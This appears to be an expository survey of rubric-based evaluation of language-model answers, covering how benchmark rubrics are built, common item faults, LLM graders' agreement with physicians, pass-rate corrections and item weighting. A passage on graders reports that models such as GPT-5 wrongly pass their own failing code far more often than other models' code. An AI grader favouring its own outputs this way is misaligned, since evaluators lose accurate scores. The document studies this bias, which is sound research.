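PRBench covers law and finance. Lawyers and finance professionals, 182 in total, wrote its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 rubric items, with between 10 and 30 items per task. The lawyers had a law degree, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Some of the items are penalty items, such as one for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

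A second expert reviewed and edited each PRBench rubric, and an automated check looked for items that broke the writing rules. An independent expert then marked each item as valid or not, and agreed with the authors 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the items are valid, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are complete, because an expert who approves items one by one can easily overlook something that no item covers.

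For questions at the edge of current research, a rubric writer may not know what a good answer contains. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains 65 such questions about AI, collected from laboratory discussions, interviews and forums. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, extracted the main insights from the original discussion and related papers, and experts corrected and extended the result. One AI researcher then wrote and weighted the rubric items, a second reviewed them, and the team tried the rubrics on sample answers. Rao and Callison-Burch count 931 items, an average of 14.3 per question.

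The rubrics in *DRACO* (2026) are longer. It has 100 research tasks based on requests that users sent to the search company Perplexity, and 26 experts wrote its 3,934 rubric items. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* that each task has 16 to 77 items. About half of the items check facts. Of the 415 penalty items, only about one in ten concerns factual accuracy, and the largest group concerns presentation. An answer therefore usually loses no points for a false statement that no item covers.

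Each DRACO rubric went through four stages. An expert drafted it with a language model's help, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert proposed revisions. The team then used the rubric to grade an answer from Perplexity's own research system. If the answer scored above 90%, the team considered the task too easy or the rubric too lenient and returned the task to its author. This happened to about 45% of tasks. Two more reviewers sent back about 10% of the remaining rubrics.

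Such a filter keeps a benchmark difficult, but it can distort the rubrics. A high score may mean that the answer was good, and a rubric author who has to bring the score down may add obscure requirements. Zheng and colleagues filtered whole cases, dropping those on which three models' combined score exceeded 50%. In both sets, a low score partly reflects how the team selected the material. Comparisons between models are safer, although a model used in the filtering is at a disadvantage.

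*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published AI research. It has 8,316 items for 20 papers, and the papers' authors helped write and check the rubrics for their own work. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes the items as a weighted tree. A broad requirement, such as reproducing an experiment, branches into smaller ones until each can have a yes-or-no verdict.

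### Nine ways to write a bad item

Even experts make recurring mistakes. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, studied 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Three experts first criticised a batch of rubrics in their own words, and a language model grouped the criticisms into draft categories. The experts then revised the categories on further batches until no new faults appeared. They ended with nine, shown here with examples for the warfarin question:

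| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of judgement has no definition or example | "Explains the risks clearly" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader lacks the fact or source needed to check | "Gives the correct dose limit" |
| Non-atomic | One item contains several requirements | "Recommends paracetamol and advises against ibuprofen" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the question requires | No item recommends a painkiller |
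| Rigid | The item is narrower than the question | "Uses the words 'do not take ibuprofen'" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items score the same thing | "Advises against ibuprofen" and "Tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen" |
| Hackability | Padding earns the points | "Lists at least five precautions" |
| Misaligned | The item scores a different task or assumes something false | "Explains how chemists discovered warfarin" |
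| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh essential ones | Five points for headings, one for the ibuprofen warning |

The first three faults mostly make verdicts inconsistent, because graders have to guess what an item means or how to score one that is only half met. The others can produce consistent verdicts about the wrong thing, so high agreement between graders doesn't rule them out.

Aich and colleagues give two tests for redundant items. The main one is whether separate items provide different information or reward the same property again. The other is to remove an item. If this changes only how the points are distributed, and not what the rubric evaluates, the item is redundant.

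Items can depend on each other without being redundant. A program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but scoring both items distinguishes a program that compiles and fails the tests from one that doesn't compile. The same is true of items 3 and 6 in the warfarin rubric. An answer that calls ibuprofen safe will normally fail item 3 and trigger item 6, while an answer that doesn't mention ibuprofen only fails item 3.

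To find out whether software could detect these faults, Aich and colleagues took 60 expert rubrics and damaged them deliberately, one fault at a time. One of their measurements was the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether an item is essential:

content validity ratio = (essential votes − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the item essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if nobody does. If four out of five do, it is 0.6. Aich and colleagues used a panel of five expert roles played by GPT-5.5, so its votes need checking against those of real experts. According to the panel's votes, 10 of the 48 expert rubrics that allowed a comparison gave more points to the less essential items.

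A simple statistical classifier used 17 such measurements to identify which of eight faults the researchers had introduced, and was right in 75.0% of cases. Weighting faults needed separate measures. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right in 56.7% of cases on a test that also included undamaged rubrics. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound. But the classifier had the advantage of measuring how each damaged rubric differed from its original. A new rubric under review has no clean original to compare it with.

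The experiment also showed that automatic quality checks can favour worse rubrics. Merging two items into one made a rubric worse but raised the average relevance of its items, since a merged item touches on more of the task. A system that writes rubrics to maximise relevance would therefore learn to merge items.

### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics are slow to write. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark in which each question and its rubric together took an expert about three hours. A language model can write a rubric in seconds, and the largest direct comparison among these studies suggests that model-written rubrics are sometimes about as good as expert ones.

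In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) worked with a system that turns recorded consultations into notes in a patient's chart. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently compared several versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. An AI grader then used the rubric to score each of these two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

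Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed this demanding test. In the other cases, the grader's scores under the rubric did not match a preference that the rubric's author had just expressed. Either the rubric or the grader could be at fault, but the result shows why writers should try a rubric on real answers before using it.

OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for every case. Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank the same ten notes and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the first four versions of the system, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with the model's. In later experiments, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other at 0.38 to 0.43 and with the model's at 0.42 to 0.46. The model's rubrics cost about a thousandth as much.

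Part of this convergence comes from the notes improving. The median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and when nearly all the notes are good, small differences decide the ranking, so even two experts will disagree about it. The researchers attribute the rest to improvements in the generated rubrics. The task also suited a model because it had the transcript and the patient's record and only needed to list what an accurate note should contain.

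Models write worse rubrics when they have less to work from. In the comparisons that Nagl reviewed, generated rubrics fell short of expert ones, but the models had to write them without a reference solution. In essay scoring, by contrast, generated rubrics matched detailed human-written ones after researchers refined them against essays that people had already marked. Xu and colleagues argue that models can't reliably write rubrics for frontier research questions, because this requires judging which insights are valuable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) warns that fully automatic rubrics can miss the finer points of a field.

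Many projects now combine the two. The DRACO experts drafted their items in conversation with a model. DeepResearch Bench II, another set of research tasks, has 9,430 items that began as automatic extracts from articles by experts. People then revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). That is about two and a half minutes per item, which is enough time to correct a fact but perhaps too little to notice an omission.

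Nagl recommends that a model's draft label each item to show whether it restates the task or the reference solution, adds an alternative, proposes a weight, or assumes something the examiner must confirm. The labels direct the examiner's attention to the parts the model made up. The examiner's review matters because a bad item affects every answer in the same way, so grading again with the same rubric will reproduce the error and make the scores look reliable.

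### A defensible answer that nobody foresaw

Even careful rubric writers may not think of every good answer. Law examiners in Germany have a rule for this: they are not allowed to mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, though they can give a weak argument fewer points than a strong one.

Suppose an exam describes a disputed sale. Question A is whether the two people made a contract, and question B is what damages the seller owes. The examiner believes there was a contract and assigns four points to A and six to B. A candidate argues convincingly that there was none, so question B never arises. If the rubric credits only the examiner's solution, the candidate gets 0 out of 10.

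Nagl describes several better rules:

- Credit the argument and not the result. "Weighs whether the seller's email was an offer" works for either conclusion, while "concludes that there was a contract" doesn't.
- Write a separate path for each defensible solution, with its own items.
- Send answers that follow an unforeseen path to a human examiner. The rubric can set aside a small share of the points, for instance up to a tenth, for sound solutions it doesn't cover, provided that the examiner gives a written reason.

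With the first rule, the candidate can earn all four points for A, but the total is still a problem. If B counts as not applicable and the maximum stays at ten, a lawful answer can't score above 0.40. If the maximum drops to four, the candidate gets 1.00 for a much shorter answer. A separate path can fix this by offering six more points for the additional argument that a lawful answer requires. Nagl's principle is that paths should carry equal weight for equal performance, whatever their length. If the exam asks candidates to discuss damages in any case, B stays in the rubric and a candidate who skips it loses the points.

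An examiner who accepts a new solution halfway through the marking should change the rubric, record the change and regrade the earlier answers on the affected items. Otherwise a candidate whose answer was marked before the change gets a lower mark than a later candidate with the same solution.

The same problem arises outside law. Someone could answer the warfarin question by asking how sudden and severe the headache is, mentioning slurred speech as a danger sign, and declining to suggest any painkiller until the patient replies. Many doctors would consider that answer reasonable, but it meets only item 4 and scores 0.20, the same as "Take paracetamol".

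Automatic graders may make the problem worse. Nagl cites a study of German case solutions in which a model that graded against a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that candidates reached by different reasoning. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

### When one wrong step spoils the next

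A follow-on error is a step that is wrong only because an earlier one was. Suppose a candidate states that the time limit for a claim is two years when it is three. The candidate then correctly works out when a two-year period ends and concludes that the claim is too late. If the first step is worth four points and the second six, the examiner has three options:

| Rule for the second step | First step | Second step | Score |
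|---|---|---|---|
| Judge it against the correct law | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Judge it against the candidate's own earlier decision | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Give reduced credit, here half | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |

Under German law, the first option is impermissible double counting, but the examiner may decide how much a follow-on error should still count. Nagl proposes judging later steps against the candidate's own decision. Under this rule, the candidate still loses points for a new mistake, such as counting the two years from the wrong date.

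A rubric writer can word an item so that a candidate doesn't lose marks twice for the same error. If the candidate has chosen the wrong time limit, they will lose marks again under the item "States that the claim expires in March 2027". The item "Correctly calculates the expiry date from the time limit the candidate has chosen" avoids this and can still be marked yes or no.

The rule is harder to apply when the first error removes the later step. In the disputed sale, suppose the contract clearly existed but a candidate wrongly denies it and so writes nothing about damages. Giving full credit for B would reward work the candidate never did, and giving none would mean losing all ten points for one mistake. Nagl suggests that the rubric record why a step is absent, since the candidate may have ruled it out defensibly, ruled it out by mistake or forgotten it. If an answer contradicts itself,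 the grader shouldn't choose whichever reading scores best.

These rules suit exams, which measure a candidate's skill, but they transfer less well to answers that people will act on. If a model gives the wrong daily limit for paracetamol and then correctly converts it into a number of tablets, the patient still takes the wrong dose. An evaluator who wants to know whether the answer is safe should judge the number of tablets against the correct limit, and can add a separate item for the calculation to assess the model's reasoning as well.

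## Deciding whether each item is met

A grader has to give each claim or rubric item a yes or no. Evaluators often use a language model for this because there are so many items to grade. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade three research systems on the 65 questions of ResearcherBench, which took 5,586 verdicts and cost $130. At one minute per verdict, a person would have needed 93 hours.

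### What the grader sees

A grader can judge one item at a time or the whole list at once. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against judging several qualities together, and they send each item to the model in a separate request. This can cause errors when items depend on each other. In their test on college chemistry answers, one question had an item for a full explanation and another, worth half as much, for a partial one. On the partial item, the model agreed with the human markers on only 5 of 32 answers, and it tended to give credit that they had withheld. The markers probably gave partial credit only to answers that fell short of a full explanation, which a grader can't infer from the partial item alone. Wording the item as "Explains the relationship partially but not fully" would have been clearer.

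Judging one item at a time has another small drawback. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models favoured their own answers slightly more when given one item at a time than when given the full list.

Whether the grader also needs sources depends on the item. A grader can check the rubric item "advises against ibuprofen" just by reading the answer, but needs outside evidence or prior knowledge to judge the claim "Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin." Examples of marked answers help in either case. On the chemistry answers, five examples per item raised the model's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on marked answers reached 86.8%.

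Sometimes the grader can't tell whether an item is met, for instance because the answer refers to a missing attachment. Rao and Callison-Burch allow a "cannot assess" verdict, but the evaluator then has to decide how to count it. Suppose an answer meets three of five equally weighted items and fails one, and the grader can't assess the last. The answer scores 0.75 if the evaluator drops that item, 0.60 if the item gets no credit, and 0.70 if it gets half credit.

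### Yes-or-no verdicts and rating scales

Clinical evaluations of language models use Likert scales more than any other format and rarely use checklists, according to the review *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*. On a Likert scale, the grader picks a level, most often from 1 to 5.

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, Google, 2025) compared rating scales with yes-or-no items on answers about metabolic health, which includes diabetes and obesity. The study split each broad rating question into many narrow yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed significantly more on the narrow questions, as measured by intraclass correlation.

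The full list took people too long, so the researchers had Gemini remove the questions that didn't apply to a given answer. Its decisions matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. The shortened list kept the gain in agreement, cut evaluation time by more than half, and made the method faster than the rating scales.

Metwally and McDuff also tested whether each format could detect a worse answer. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model answered health questions once with the person's full data and once without key measurements. An automatic grader using yes-or-no questions consistently scored the second answer lower. When it used rating scales, the drop was smaller and less consistent. The test probably favours narrow questions, which can ask directly whether an answer uses a particular measurement. The researchers also changed both the width of the questions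 and the number of possible replies, so the better agreement may come mostly from asking narrower questions.

Two smaller comparisons also found better agreement on yes-or-no items. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026), models scored 122 patient summaries by medical students. They matched the experts more often on two yes-or-no items than on four items with three levels. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It gave the reference verdict 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no item, but 38% to 58% of the time on four graded qualities such as helpfulness. On those four, it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time.

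Exact matches are harder to get when a scale has more levels, and the graded items were also harder to judge. It is easier to decide whether a summary identifies the patient than whether it narrows down the diagnosis well. Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer distinctions of a rating scale are sometimes useful. A yes-or-no rubric can capture some of these distinctions with more items, such as one for each warning sign of a bleed.

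### How often physicians disagree

Experts often disagree even on yes-or-no items. For HealthBench, 186 physicians graded model answers against the 34 consensus criteria. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed these verdicts. The pass rate was 77.0%, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Two graders who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Cohen's kappa compares the actual disagreement with this chance level:

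kappa = 1 − actual disagreement / chance disagreement

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 for graders who agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 for graders who always agree. For the HealthBench physicians, it is about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts by source:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
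| Which criterion it was about | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Physicians differ little in overall strictness. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Answers meet some criteria more often than others, but the criterion explains just 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

The remaining 81.8% combines noise in how physicians judge particular cases with real differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the answer. They overstate the noise by attributing the whole remainder to it. The disagreement rate allows a rough split. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, which makes it about 0.11 here, out of a total of 0.18. So roughly 60% of the variation comes from physicians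 reaching different verdicts on the same case, and the rest comes from differences between cases that they agree about.

Missing information explains some of the disputes. For 8,526 cases, a separate round of physician review had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Disputed cases | Odds of a dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
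| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to whether graders disagreed, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit it. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement. In the warfarin example, graders could easily disagree about "tells the patient to go to hospital now" if the patient never says how bad the headache is. The evaluator can add the detail to the question, or state in the item what the grader should assume. But most disputes would probably remain after such fixes, because these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explains much of the rest.

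This makes the physicians an imperfect reference standard. Only two of them gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases, so most disputes are ties. Even a grader that matched every unanimous pair could match only one of the two verdicts in a disputed case, so it would agree with about 89% of all individual verdicts. When a model disagrees with a physician, it may be wrong, or it may have given the verdict that a second physician would have given.

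No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show whether disagreements come from lasting differences of opinion or passing lapses. Lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Collecting more verdicts per case would average out lapses. If the differences are lasting, an evaluator can report a grader's accuracy separately for disputed and undisputed cases.

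### Comparing a model with physicians

GPT-4.1, the model that OpenAI used as HealthBench's grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines two kinds of error. For "met" verdicts, it is

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + grader only + physician only)

where "both" is the number of items that the grader and the physician pass, and the other two terms count the items that only one of them passes. The same formula gives an F1 for "not met" verdicts, and macro F1 is the average of the two.

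Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by passing everything. On HealthBench, such a grader would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of only 0.44.

Given HealthBench's pass rate and disagreement rate, one physician scored against another would get a macro F1 of about 0.68. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

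A grader with a good macro F1 can still have a large bias in its pass rate. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same answers to their Chinese clinical cases, with 82,500 verdicts from each group. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers. GPT-5.1 as a grader averaged 0.759 against the two groups, within that range. But it passed only 36.9% of items, while the physicians passed 51.0% and 54.3%. These figures imply that GPT-5.1 passed about 65% of the items that the first group passed and failed about 92% of the items that group failed.

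Zheng and colleagues kept GPT-5.1 as their main grader partly because a strict grader gives conservative scores. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts, and it reached 0.826 on answers from models it hadn't seen in training.

### Agreement between models and between runs

Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether their two ResearcherBench graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed only about minor items, in which case the disagreements would matter less. The experts had given each item a weight from 1 to 3.

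| Weight of the item | Paired verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The graders disagreed most often on minor items, but they also disagreed on almost a fifth of the core ones. In 75% of disagreements, Gemini passed the item and Claude failed it, so Gemini gave every system a higher score. Both ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions.

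A model agrees with itself much more often. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers and items three times. Any two runs agreed on 94.6% to 95.2% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and all three agreed on about 92%. On items met by 10% to 90% of answers, agreement between two runs fell to 88.9%.

Scores were less stable than these figures suggest. When two answers to the same question had different scores, a repeat run kept them in the same order only about 71% of the time. With 20 items per answer, 95% agreement means about one changed verdict per answer. That is enough to reverse the order of two answers with similar scores, and the answers here all came from one model responding to the same prompt.

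Verdicts can be repeatable and still wrong, as when a grader passes every item regardless of the answer. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores in five runs (intraclass correlation of at least 0.99), but even with the best instructions it matched the experts' scores only 71% of the time. Mistral Large was slightly less consistent but matched them 77% of the time. Taking a majority vote across runs of the same model removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

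Problems may also come from the items themselves. Shah and colleagues found that scoring a clinical note twice against the same clinician's rubric usually gave the same result, with a median difference of zero, but switching to a second clinician's rubric often changed which notes ranked higher.

### Correcting the pass rate

Errors on single items don't simply cancel when an evaluator adds up the verdicts. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and 80% of the items in a large set are truly met. The grader passes 90% of the met items and wrongly passes 20% of the unmet ones:

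observed pass rate = 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, the calculation also works backwards. Write p for the observed pass rate and t for the true one:

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain t gives

p = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

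Here, t = (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80, the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

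The direction of the distortion depends on how good the answers are:

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 90% |

This grader overrates weak answers and underrates strong ones, so a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 7.

The correction works for averages over many items but not for single answers. This grader would give the ten-claim warfarin answer 0.83 on average instead of 0.90. It would also pass the ibuprofen claim one time in five, and no formula applied to the total score can show whether it did so in a given case.

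To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator usually has people grade a sample of the same items, so the corrected rate depends on who grades them. For GPT-5.1 on the Chinese cases, the formula gives 51% with the first group of physicians as the reference and 54% with the second. Without any trusted verdicts, the evaluator has to use a latent class model instead.

The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An error of 2 points in the observed rate becomes about 3 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.7, and 20 points when J is 0.1.

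### When error rates differ between models

To save on human grading, an evaluator may estimate the error rates once and use them for every model under comparison. This works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on all the models' answers. Suppose it is more lenient towards model B and passes half of B's unmet items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 76% |
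| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Observed pass rate | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 80.0% | 76.0% |

Model A is better by 4 points, but B leads by 4.4 points in the uncorrected scores. Correcting both models' scores with A's error rates widens B's false lead to 6.3 points.

A grader's leniency towards its own answers can produce such a difference. Pombal and colleagues measured this leniency on programming tasks, where each item was a test that the code either passed or failed, so the correct verdict was known. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had, the most extreme result among the 12 graders. On HealthBench, where the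 reference was a majority vote of five models, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Penalty items were especially prone to this bias. In a test on simple writing instructions, a panel of five models from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On the biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and another had 0.18 and 0.53. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. On the mathematics questions, the second grader's J values were 0.64 and 0.67, and the estimators worked fairly well. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared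 correction gave worse results than no correction.

Fiedler recommends having people grade a sample of each model's answers and reporting J for each model. If the values clearly differ, applying the same correction to every model is unsafe. It can also be unsafe when the values are similar, because sensitivity and specificity can both change while their sum, and therefore J, stays the same.

Once each model has its own human-graded sample, the evaluator can also use a method called PPI++, which doesn't divide by J:

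estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other answers − grader's pass rate on the sample)

The factor λ controls how much the grader's verdicts count, and the method sets it to keep random error low. Suppose people pass 79% of the sample, while the grader passes 75% of the sample and 76% of the other answers. With λ = 1, the estimate is 79 + (76 − 75) = 80%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable when the grader was poor and when the grader's error rates differed between the models. However, each model added to the comparison requires a new round of human grading.

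## Weighting the items and adding them up

Once every item has a verdict, the evaluator adds up the points for the items met and divides by the total points for all items. If every item has equal weight, the score is the share of items met. Experts can instead choose how many points each item is worth.

If the rubric also has penalty items, the formula becomes

score = (points earned − penalties) / maximum points

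*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to 2,756 medical cases from online communities by the same rule as HealthBench. The maximum score counts only the positive items, and a result below 0 becomes 0. The weights also have the same range, from −10 to +10.

With equal weights, the ten-claim warfarin answer scores 0.90, as before. If the ibuprofen item is worth ten points and the other nine are worth one each, the answer earns 9 of 19 points, or 0.47. If the ibuprofen advice instead carries a ten-point penalty and the other nine items are worth one point each, the total is 9 − 10 = −1, which is scored as 0.

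These scores also depend on how many other items there are. The last column shows the same mistake in an answer that gets thirty other one-point items right:

| Rule for the ibuprofen item | Nine other items met | Thirty other items met |
|---|---|---|
| One point, like the rest | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Ten points | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Ten-point penalty | 0.00 | 0.67 |

A penalty that reduces a short answer's score to zero lowers a long answer's score by only a third. The cut-off at zero also hides differences between answers, because an answer containing only the ibuprofen advice would score 0 too.

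### What could justify a weight

Weights determine how many minor items make up for an error on an important one. If the ibuprofen item is worth ten points and each minor fact is worth one, ten additional minor facts make up for getting the ibuprofen item wrong. An evaluator should be able to explain why they chose ten points rather than five or fifty.

Possible reasons for giving one item more weight than another include the harm that a failure would cause, the strength of the medical evidence, and how well the resulting total predicts experts' judgements of whole answers. These reasons can support different weights. For example, readers may care a great deal about a friendly tone that makes no difference to the patient's safety.

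Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *GAPS* that people weight the items in medical rubrics such as HealthBench without giving a transparent rationale or tying the weights to the strength of the evidence. The weights may therefore reflect different personal standards from one item to the next.

In one lung cancer benchmark, an AI agent derives the items from clinical guidelines and the studies they cite. It sorts the positive items into "must-have", "should-have" and "nice-to-have", and the negative ones into four levels of harm. Every item in a tier has the same weight. Penalties rise with the level of harm, but a critical error sets the whole score to zero.

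Sorting items into tiers, such as must-have and nice-to-have, makes the weights more consistent and easier to challenge. But guidelines can at most justify the order of the tiers. No clinical trial shows whether a must-have item should count as much as two nice-to-have items or ten.

LiveMedBench's weights have an even weaker basis. A language model with only 4 billion parameters assigns them, with instructions to reserve the extreme values for life-critical details. Two physicians checked whether a sample of 292 items was accurate and relevant, but not whether the weights were right. Each case has only about six items, so one ten-point item can decide most of the score.

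### Comparing expert weights with a simulated panel

Aich and colleagues tested whether experts give more points to the items that a good answer needs most. They used 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for command-line computing tasks. A panel of five simulated experts voted on whether each item was essential. The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the items' ranking by weight with their ranking by votes. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

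The weights correlated only weakly with the votes, with a mean correlation of 0.195. This average covers 48 rubrics, including the 10 with negative correlations. In each of the other 12 rubrics, every item got the same number of votes, so there was no order to compare.

The low average may make the weights look worse than they are. Five votes allow only six possible results per item, so many items tie, which limits how closely any weights can match the votes. On average, 83.5% of the points went to items that most of the panel considered essential, although almost any weights would give a high share if the panel considered most items essential. An essential item also doesn't always deserve many points. A discharge letter must name the patient, but an evaluator might reasonably give that one point because every competent letter does it.

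GPT-5.5 played all five panel members and wrote their one-line profiles for each task. For a task on emergency heart care, the roles included a cardiologist, a paramedic and a documentation auditor. If GPT-5.5 underrates a requirement, all five roles may well underrate it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. When such a panel disagrees with a rubric's weights, the rubric's authors have a good reason to look again, but the disagreement doesn't show that they were wrong. Showing that would require human specialists to vote on the same items, preferably with evidence about what happens when an answer fails them.

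### How much score survives one essential failure

Aich and colleagues also calculated the highest score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one essential item and getting everything else right:

retention = 1 − points of the cheapest essential item / all points

Here "all points" includes the size of any penalties. The average for the 60 expert rubrics was 0.950, so an answer could typically fail an item that most of the panel considered essential and still score about 95%.

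Part of this comes from the number of items. Any rubric with 20 equally weighted items has a retention of 0.95, and the ten warfarin items have a retention of 0.90.

Raising the weight of one item can make the problem worse, because it reduces the penalty for failing any of the others. Suppose the warning signs of a bleed are also essential. With ten points on the ibuprofen item, an answer that gets ibuprofen wrong scores only 0.47, but an answer that omits the warning signs scores 18/19, or 0.95, up from 0.90.

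Aich and colleagues moved points from essential to inessential items in 35 rubrics to test how well their measures detect bad weights. The rank correlation dropped from 0.19 to −0.52 after the smallest shift and then barely changed. The share of points on essential items fell steadily, from 0.72 to 0.08, and retention rose from 0.956 to 0.996. The share and retention are therefore better measures of how much weight is misplaced, since the rank correlation mainly shows whether the order has changed.

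### The case for equal weights

Some researchers have long argued that the choice of weights hardly matters. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that when many items correlate positively, totals based on different sets of positive weights come out nearly the same. Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that equal weights usually predict an outcome almost as well as carefully fitted ones, provided each variable counts in the right direction. In 1979 Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which equally weighted sums predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgements did, and concluded that choosing the right variables matters more than weighting them.

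A simplified case shows why. Suppose there are n items, each with a variance of 1 across answers, and every pair of items has the correlation r. Scale the weights so that their average is 1, and let c be their standard deviation. Then

variance of the equally weighted total = n(1 + (n − 1)r)

covariance of the two totals = n(1 + (n − 1)r)

variance of the weighted total = n(1 + (n − 1)r) + nc²(1 − r)

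Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

correlation of the two totals = 1 / √(1 + c²(1 − r) / (1 + (n − 1)r))

If r is positive, the fraction under the root shrinks as n grows, and the correlation approaches 1. Some values:

| Items and weights | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, half with 1 point and half with 3 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
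| 10 items, nine with 1 point and one with 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

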